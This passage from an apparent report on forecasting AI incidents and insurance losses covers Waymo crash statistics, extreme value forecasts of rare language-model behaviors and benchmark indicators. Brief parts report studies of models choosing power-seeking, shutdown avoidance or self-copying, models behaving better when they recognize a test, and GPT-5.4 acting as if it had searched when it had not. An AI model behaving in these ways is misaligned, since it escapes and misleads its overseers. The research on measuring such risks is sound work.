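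Trout and colleagues argue that including prevented harms makes their estimate of the fall conservative. This is true only if prevented harms are a growing share of the company figures, because a constant share cancels out when each series is scaled to start at 1. Their lawsuit count also includes copyright disputes over training, because their search terms include the names of training datasets such as Books3. Those disputes have little to do with how much people later use a model.

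### What elasticity the ratio implies

Trout and colleagues do not calculate an elasticity, but their two indices imply one:

log 3.77 / log 19.26 ≈ 0.45

At that elasticity, a tenfold rise in use would multiply recorded incidents by about 2.8. Leaving out one series at a time gives elasticities from 0.32 to 0.60. Individual pairs of series differ even more. Lawsuits grew about threefold while business spending grew 25-fold, which implies an elasticity of 0.34. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. That implies an elasticity of 0.93, at which a tenfold rise in use would multiply incidents by 8.5.

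The figure of 0.45 also can't be read as the effect of use on harm, because reporting may have changed too. The fall to 19.6 percent could come entirely from safer systems, entirely from less complete reporting, or from both, if harm per use and the share of incidents reported each fell to about 44 percent of their earlier levels. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting strongly affects the AI Incident Database, since individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

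Even with perfect reporting, we could not separate the effect of use from the effects of other changes over the same years. Each row of the table below matches the growth from 2023 to 2025 exactly.

| Elasticity | Other change per year | Next year's incidents if use stays flat | Next year's incidents if use grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% fall | 0.44 times this year's | 4.4 times |
| 0.45 | None | Unchanged | 2.8 times |
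| 0 | 94% rise | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |

In the top row, incidents are proportional to use, but each use becomes safer or less likely to generate a report. In the bottom row, use has no effect and something else drives the growth. The 2024 values could help distinguish the rows only if use had grown much faster in one year than in the other, and a single extra data point would be of little help in estimating the margin of error.

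Data from many customers of the same model would be more useful, because in any given month the level of press interest is the same for all of them, but some use the model far more than others. Insurers might be able to collect such data. Trout and colleagues recommend that they work with model providers to track each policyholder's use. Heavy users may still give the model different tasks than light users do.

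### Crash rates for driverless cars

Raw crash counts for driverless cars are misleading because they don't account for miles driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the higher counts at Waymo and Cruise to their larger deployments. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. However, no national rule requires them to disclose their mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS considers it impossible to know how common crashes are for other companies.

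Mandatory reporting also did not make the crash counts comparable with those for human drivers. Until June 2025 the federal rules covered any physical contact, while people generally report only crashes that cause injury or substantial damage, and often not even those. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the same institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. From the descriptions of these crashes, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent to the police, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

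Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which reached 220.6 million miles in March 2026. It extends a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The rates below are per million miles.

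| Outcome | Waymo cars | Human benchmark | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Crash with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | Waymo |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 0.30 | 1.68 | Waymo |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | Waymo |

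The two analyses define injury crashes differently, and their rates differ by a factor of about 2.5, but in both, Waymo's rate is slightly under a fifth of the human rate. Waymo's rate is lower partly because nearly half of its cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure.

These data also allow a direct estimate of elasticity. Teoh and colleagues counted 16 driverless Waymo crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and their rates imply that mileage rose from about 9 million to 40 million. Crashes grew 2.9-fold while miles grew 4.4-fold, an elasticity of 0.73. The 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.1, so crashes may have grown in proportion to miles.

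A longer comparison also suggests that injury crashes have grown nearly in proportion to miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. At 220.6 million miles, the reduction was 82 percent. Waymo's cities and the human benchmarks changed in the meantime, so this is only a rough check.

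The number of crashes caused by other drivers may stay roughly proportional to miles driven even if the software improves. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into Waymo cars only 40 percent less often.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to provide useful evidence. If a fleet has had no fatal crashes, the number of miles needed to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below λ per mile is

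n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and obtained 275 million miles. They also calculated the miles needed for harder questions and for more common outcomes:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
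| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. If driverless cars cut the death rate by 80 percent, about 580 million miles would give a more than 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths on average over that distance, so two or fewer deaths from driverless cars would be convincing. Waymo could drive that far fairly soon. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts its total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, which means it drove another 50 million in the next three months.

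A stricter standard requires even more driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that demonstrating a death rate half that of human drivers would take 844 million miles without a death, including a safety factor of two.

The required mileage also depends on the human benchmark. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on urban streets were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. To show a lower rate than that, a fleet would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash, about half of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths, while this one counts involvements, so a crash between two cars that kills one person is one death but two involvements.

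Waymo had no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in Teoh and colleagues' study, but at the human rate it would have had only 1.1 on average, with a 33 percent chance of none. Waymo also reports a 100 percent reduction in crashes with serious injury or death in Atlanta, but it estimates that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same 5.4 million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of having none.

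Chatbots accumulate uses far more quickly than cars accumulate miles, but with them the harder part is knowing whether harm occurred.

### When more use makes incidents larger

The mileage calculations assume that failures are independent, but cars in a fleet may run the same software, so one faulty update could cause many crashes in a day. Millions of safe miles with an earlier version would not rule this out.

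The same applies to businesses that rely on the same AI model. Trout and colleagues call such a shared dependency a single point of failure, because nearly everything that relies on it fails when it does. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, there will be about ten a year, and between 3 and 18 in 99 years out of 100. If every failure comes from a defect in one shared model, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 failures happen together in one year out of 100, on average, and the other 99 years have none. A ten-year record would then have a 90 percent chance of showing no failures.

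Doubling the number of businesses to 2,000 would double the number of independent failures. A shared defect would still cause one event per century on average, but each event would hit twice as many businesses. If the businesses instead split equally among ten models with separate defects, events would be about ten times as frequent and a tenth as large.

For an insurer, it matters which of these happens. Suppose that use grows tenfold in the invented example with six incidents a year above $1 million:

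| Effect of tenfold use | Rate above $100 million, per year | Return period for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many incidents | 0.59 | 30 years |
| The same number of incidents, each ten times as costly | 0.89 | 17 years |

Total losses grow tenfold whether there are ten times as many incidents or every loss is ten times as large, but very large losses become more common in the second case. Ten times as many incidents would raise the rate of very large losses tenfold. Making every loss ten times as large multiplies that rate by 10 to the power of the tail index, which is 1.25 here, for an increase of about 18-fold. With a tail index of 0.7, as some studies find for cyber losses, the increase would be only fivefold, and ten times as many incidents would be worse.

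A conditioned model could allow for both effects by relating the incident rate to total use, and the scale of losses to use of the most popular model. Total use alone isn't enough, because it can stay the same while customers move to a single provider. The record of AI incidents is too short to estimate the two effects separately. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track their exposure to frontier AI across all their policies, and that reinsurers develop or commission catastrophe scenarios.

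A severe incident can also reduce later use. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to shut down driverless programs. If a provider suspended a widely used model after a disaster, a forecast that extrapolated earlier growth in use would overstate later exposure, at least until customers moved to another model.

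## Forecasting rare model behavior from a small test set

Usage figures show how many chances a model has to cause harm, but not how likely it is to misbehave each time. Developers can measure that likelihood before release, but only on a small scale. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a behavior that never appears in testing may still appear daily in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to forecast such behaviors. They estimate how likely a model is to show a behavior on each test query, then extrapolate from the few queries with the highest estimates to a much larger number of queries.

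### Measuring the risk of a query

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. The elicitation probability, *p*(*x*), is the chance that one sampled answer to query *x* shows a specified behavior. Estimating it distinguishes a query with a one-in-1,000 chance from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, which would usually look equally safe if a developer sampled only one answer to each.

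For *n* queries drawn from the same source, Jones and colleagues define three further measures:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | max *p*(*x*ᵢ) | The elicitation probability of the most dangerous of the *n* queries |
| Behavior frequency | P(*p*(*x*) > τ) | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5 |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − ∏(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ)) | The chance that at least one answer shows the behavior, with one answer per query |

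The three measures can differ widely. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the worst-query risk is also only 0.00001 and no query comes near a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

### From ten scores to a straight line

All three measures depend on the top of the distribution of elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one query in *n* reaches:

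P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

*Q*(*n*) is also the forecast of worst-query risk for *n* queries. A test set of 1,000 queries gives a good estimate of *Q*(100) and a rough one of *Q*(1,000), but estimating *Q*(100,000) requires extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate on a transformed scale. They convert each elicitation probability into an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

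As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the score goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, so any extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability.

They then assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three possible limits for the maximum of many random values. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

P(ψ > s) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β))

When *s* is large, the term e^(−(s − μ)/β) is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, the logarithm of the probability is nearly a straight line:

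log P(ψ > s) ≈ −(s − μ)/β = as + b

This is the generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of zero, applied to scores instead of losses. Setting the probability equal to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds:

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper has log *n* − *b* here, which is a sign error.) The slope *a* is negative, so the top score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test set, and call this the Gumbel-tail method.

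The extreme value theorem does not guarantee a Gumbel limit, because the scores could have a heavier tail or an upper bound. Jones and colleagues expect one by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power for optimization. Searching *n* queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is loose, and the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

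Suppose that the top quantile is 0.0001 at 100 queries and 0.001 at 1,000. The line through those two points gives the last two rows:

| Queries, *n* | *Q*(*n*) | −log *Q*(*n*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 5.18 | −1.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 3.89 | −1.36 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score, which multiplies −log *Q* by 0.75. The probability grows tenfold in the first step, 5.6-fold in the second and 3.7-fold in the third. Assuming tenfold growth at every step would give a probability of 0.1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10 at ten million.

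The same line gives the behavior frequency. The line reaches 0.1 at about 6.6 million queries, so about one query in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 0.1. At 100,000 queries, the most dangerous 1 percent alone contribute 42 percent to the aggregate risk, although the worst query would produce the behavior only about once in 50 answers.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They ran these queries on two Claude models and the corresponding base models. In most experiments they computed the probability that the model would output a specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because this takes only one run of the model per query. They fitted the line to test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, used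 it to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecasts with the true maximum.

The log-normal baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
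| Dangerous information: worst-query risk, all test sets | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same, with 100 test queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| The same, with 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk, up to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

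On a log10 scale, errors of 1.7 and 2.4 correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports a better result, with 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

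Errors in behavior frequency can be much larger because a small change in the line greatly shifts the point where it crosses the threshold. In the invented example, raising the quantile at 1,000 queries from 0.001 to 0.002 triples the forecast at 100,000 queries but makes queries with an elicitation probability above 0.1 about 20 times as common.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. A perfect estimate of *Q*(*n*) would be too low about 63 percent of the time, because the highest of *n* queries exceeds *Q*(*n*) that often. Jones and colleagues instead expect an unbiased method to underestimate half the time. Measured against the 63 percent figure, the Gumbel-tail method clearly tends to overestimate.

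Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with the number of queries. This bias errs toward caution, but its size depends on the shape of the tail, so a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin.

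The experiments on misaligned actions used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average absolute error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer more likely than not. On those questions the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. When Jones and colleagues combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods performed about equally well.

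### What the comparison shows

Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores makes the forecast for the most dangerous queries depend mostly on ordinary ones. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores, and its better results suggest that ordinary queries provide little information about the extremes. Its advantage was small with 100 test queries, perhaps because the ten highest scores are then the top tenth of the distribution, which includes scores that are not extreme.

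A model of the whole distribution can still work better on a neighboring problem. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast success over many attempts at the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A query with an elicitation probability of 0.02 has an 87 percent chance of producing the behavior at least once in 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the success probabilities of all the problems, and it predicted better than a straight line through the logarithms of the success rates. The straight line failed partly because its points came from the same samples, so their errors were correlated, and partly because small numbers of attempts may not yet follow the pattern that holds for large ones. The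 second problem can affect the Gumbel-tail method too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a model similar to Kazdan and colleagues' for repeated attacks.

Jones and colleagues compare two methods of extrapolating a tail, but do not compare either with a constant incident rate. Both methods assume that every new query comes from the same distribution, so the expected number of answers showing the behavior grows in proportion to the number of queries. The study assumes this elasticity of 1 without testing it. The results therefore show which method extrapolates better, but not whether an indicator predicts incidents better than a constant rate does.

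One smaller experiment did compare the Gumbel-tail method with a forecast of no change. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful dangerous information. The no-change forecast, which was the highest elicitation probability in the test set, had an average error of 0.47 powers of ten, against 0.17 for the Gumbel-tail method. But it was a weak baseline, since the highest of 10,000 values will usually exceed the highest of 1,000.

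### A test against last year's rate

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies showing each type of misbehavior as the forecast of its rate after release. For comparison, they also used the preceding model's rate as a forecast.

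In 11 of 20 categories of misbehavior, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate better than a forecast that the rate would not change, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when the rate changes little, but a developer cannot know in advance which categories those will be.

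The largest error was 21-fold. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations. The forecast was 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably.

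Even with simulation, forecasters still need to extrapolate. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, but this would not help with failures that only a new capability or tool makes possible.

### Queries that the test set lacks

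Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Their experiments nearly guarantee this, because one model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions. Real users' queries are more varied. If one query in 5,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of containing none, while 100,000 later queries will contain about 20. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores give no information about these dangerous queries.

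Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. Their risk score was based on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These figures exaggerate the usual error because the test set was very small and the researchers chose the worst size for each model. In a separate analysis of a similar score, forecasts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000, so the direction of the bias is hard to know in advance.

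Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores fall on the line. On the toxic prompts, one version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. The training requires large sets of prompts that resemble later use, and it could improve the scores without making the model safer, for example if the offensive word came later in the reply.

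Small changes in wording matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat any safeguards. In one case, the elicitation probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers used 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both groups. This made the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

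Users also learn from one another. If someone finds a query with an elicitation probability of 0.02 and posts it online, 10,000 people may send it and receive about 200 dangerous answers. In the invented example, a random sample of 100,000 queries contains only about one query that dangerous. Jones and colleagues exclude users who adapt in this way, although we should most expect them in cases of deliberate misuse.

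Even without such users, a slope estimated from ten scores is imprecise. For ten values from an exponential tail, the standard error of the estimated scale is about 32 percent. In the invented example, this gives a range of 0.004 to 0.07 for the forecast at 100,000 queries, even if the value at 1,000 queries is exactly right. Jones and colleagues give no such intervals. They also tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of one million.

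### Measuring very small probabilities

The straight-line fit also depends on accurate elicitation probabilities. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same dangerous answer, while sampling many answers to every query takes a lot of compute. If a query's elicitation probability is 0.0001, 500 sampled answers would include the behavior only about one time in 20.

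Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then give each answer a weight:

p(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ [P_original(yᵢ) / P_altered(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is one of *k* sampled answers, and *h* is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its judge is another language model, which can make mistakes.

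Testing only one answer per query can miss many harmful requests that a model sometimes answers. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74 percent at least once in 10,000 samples.

Other researchers estimate how often a rare output occurs across many different inputs. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) began this work by comparing importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal activity. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests such methods on small models, for outputs with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The best method depended on the scoring rule. A method with little bias often scored best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally,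 but one that tended to overestimate could score best when underestimates counted much more. The error measure in Jones and colleagues' study weights overestimates and underestimates equally, which may not suit a regulator who worries mainly about missed dangers.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate the frequency of rare behavior without access to a model's internals. They split a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If a tenth of prompts pass the first stage, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third, the probability of passing all three is one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output. But they build their prompts from randomly chosen tokens, and they describe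 the results as reference measures, not estimates for real use. The results can help compare models but cannot supply the harm rate in an incident forecast.

### From a behavior to a severe incident

A dangerous answer does not necessarily lead to an incident. In Jones and colleagues' main experiments, the behavior was producing a particular sentence or key word, which might be of no practical use to the person asking. A multiple-choice answer in favor of seeking power may also poorly predict what a model does when it has real tools.

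An answer showing the behavior leads to a severe misuse incident only if it gets past the provider's filters, the user is willing and able to act on it, and the resulting harm exceeds the severity threshold. Suppose users send 100 million queries a year like those in the invented example. The most dangerous 1 percent would produce about 550 answers showing the behavior. If filters stop 90 percent of these, users act on one in 50 of the rest, and one attempt in 1,000 causes severe harm, the expected rate is about 0.001 severe incidents a year.

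The last three fractions are guesses, and elicitation probabilities provide no information about them. If each could independently be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the combined margin is a factor of about 54. This gives a range from 0.00002 to 0.06 a year, before allowing for any error in the forecast of the behavior. The fractions can also change over time. More capable models may give more useful answers, and better filters would stop more of those answers. Benchmark scores might help to track the change in usefulness.

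AI agents can cause harm without a person acting on their output. An agent that deletes a company's records has caused damage as soon as it acts, so forecasting the behavior is closer to forecasting the incident. The amount of damage depends on the agent's permissions and on whether the company has backups.

The Gumbel-tail method also does not estimate the size of losses. It applies extreme value theory to the probability that a query elicits a behavior, and a query that is very likely to elicit the behavior can lead to only trivial harm. An insurer would need a separate severity distribution, fitted to actual losses, to estimate how often incidents cost more than $100 million.

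## Benchmark results and safety tests as indicators

An elicitation probability describes how one model responds to one set of queries. To forecast incidents across many models and several years, analysts need an indicator they can compare between models. The most widely available one is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. In the log-linear model of the incident rate, this score is the covariate *z*, with coefficient *c*.

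### Conditions for a good indicator

To serve as a leading indicator, a score must be available before the incidents occur. Its relationship with harm must also be stable, because analysts estimate that relationship from older models and apply it to newer ones. The score must still distinguish between models as they improve, and it must keep measuring the same thing once developers try to raise it.

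Benchmarks give early warning because developers can test a model before releasing it. The warning is longer for some kinds of misuse, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, trail the best closed models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the strongest open-weight model in its cyber tests, from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The scores of the best closed models therefore indicate what unsupervised attackers may soon be able to do. But the gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the warning is getting shorter. Because it is less than a year, an insurer who sells annual policies would still have to forecast the scores.

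Capability scores are a less dependable guide to harm. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of comparable capability. The results varied greatly between developers, apparently because their safeguards differed. A capability score would not reflect that difference or change if a developer strengthened its filters. Safety evaluations, which test for harmful or unreliable behavior, are more closely linked to incidents. However, models that recognize a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which weakens safety scores as indicators.

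### Scores near their ceiling

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." A saturated test can hide large differences between models. Two Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 percent on an older test of materials science, but their scores on the harder *FrontierMat* (2026) were 18.7 points apart.

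Part of the problem is that equal gains in accuracy do not reduce incidents equally. If incidents are proportional to failures, going from 98 to 99 percent correct halves them, while going from 50 to 51 percent reduces them by only 2 percent. An analyst can instead use the logarithm of the failure rate as the covariate, so that every halving counts equally. But low failure rates are hard to measure. On a test of 100 questions, models that fail 1 percent and 2 percent of the time make one and two errors on average, so chance can easily reverse their order.

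Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are close to the maximum. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

A composite index delays saturation by combining easy and hard tests. A common method assumes that a model with capability *C* gets this score on a test of difficulty *D*:

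score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where *k* is how sharply the test separates models. With *k* at 1 and a difficulty of 0, models with capabilities of 4 and 5 score 98.2 and 99.3 percent. On a test with a difficulty of 5 they score 27 and 50 percent. The index estimates *C* from all the tests at once, so the hard test supplies the information that the easy one lacks.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the cyberattack skills of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were close to saturated. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, but the gap became clear only when Epoch AI's composite cyber index included newer tests. Such an index has to keep adding tests, and each addition can change the estimates for older models. A general index can also rise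 because of skills unrelated to harm.

Task-length measures have no fixed maximum. They estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given probability, based on how long those tasks take a human expert. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. However, testers need longer tasks as models improve, and people to time on them. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. An attacker can pay for more tokens, so the same score may correspond to more danger as computing gets cheaper.

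| Indicator | Link with harm | Effect of improving models | Resistance to optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single capability benchmark | Indirect, and changes with safeguards | Soon saturates | Weak if the questions are public |
| Composite index | Indirect | Lasts as long as new tests arrive | Better, because developers must raise many scores |
| Task length | Closer for agents that work alone | Needs longer tasks | Depends on keeping the tasks private |
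| Safety evaluation | Direct for the failures it covers | Failures become too rare to count | Weak if sales or premiums depend on it |

### Capability and reliability

A model that can solve a task may not solve it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every variant and every repeated attempt, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

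If a model made four attempts at each of four variants and each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of failure, only 0.97^16, or 61 percent, of groups would be free of errors. The actual figure was much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain groups. This matters to an insurer because a customer whose work depends on one of a model's weaknesses could have many claims while most customers have none. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

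The exam does not estimate failure rates in normal use, because its writers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had failed. It also may not distinguish between models for long, because Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress within six months and asks the public for new questions.

Rabanser and colleagues tested how reliability changed over time across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using customer service tasks and general assistant tasks that require web browsing and several steps. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and simulated faults in the agents' tools. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability improved only moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. *SO-Arena*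 (2026) also found that more capable models are not always more reliable. The two most reliable of its 18 models ranked sixth and eighth in performance.

Reliability scores don't measure how often an agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, while one that fails every time gets the maximum of 1. The measure helps people judge whether they can anticipate an agent's behavior, but an analyst who used it alone to forecast incidents could rank an agent that always fails as the safest.

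Trout and colleagues cite experimental evidence that capability is improving faster than both reliability and safety. The claim about reliability is consistent with these results, but the one about safety is more doubtful, because Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke the rules of their tasks markedly less often than earlier ones.

### Fewer failures, larger losses

As AI agents become more capable, severe accidents can become more common even while accidents overall become rarer. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so people give it larger jobs and wider permissions, and each remaining mistake can do more damage. Trout and colleagues see this pattern in the falling ratio of incidents to usage and in the growing number of wrongful death lawsuits, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. But the largest losses could also grow because there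 are more incidents in total, so the public record does not establish the pattern.

Suppose a new model halves the number of failures per use but doubles the loss from each, and use stays the same. In the invented example with six incidents a year above $1 million, the number above $1 million falls to about four a year, but the number above $100 million rises from 0.059 to 0.069 a year. An analyst who counted all incidents without separating them by size would conclude that the new model was safer.

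For very large losses, multiplying the number of failures by *f* and the size of every loss by *m* changes the rate by a factor of

f × m^(1/ξ)

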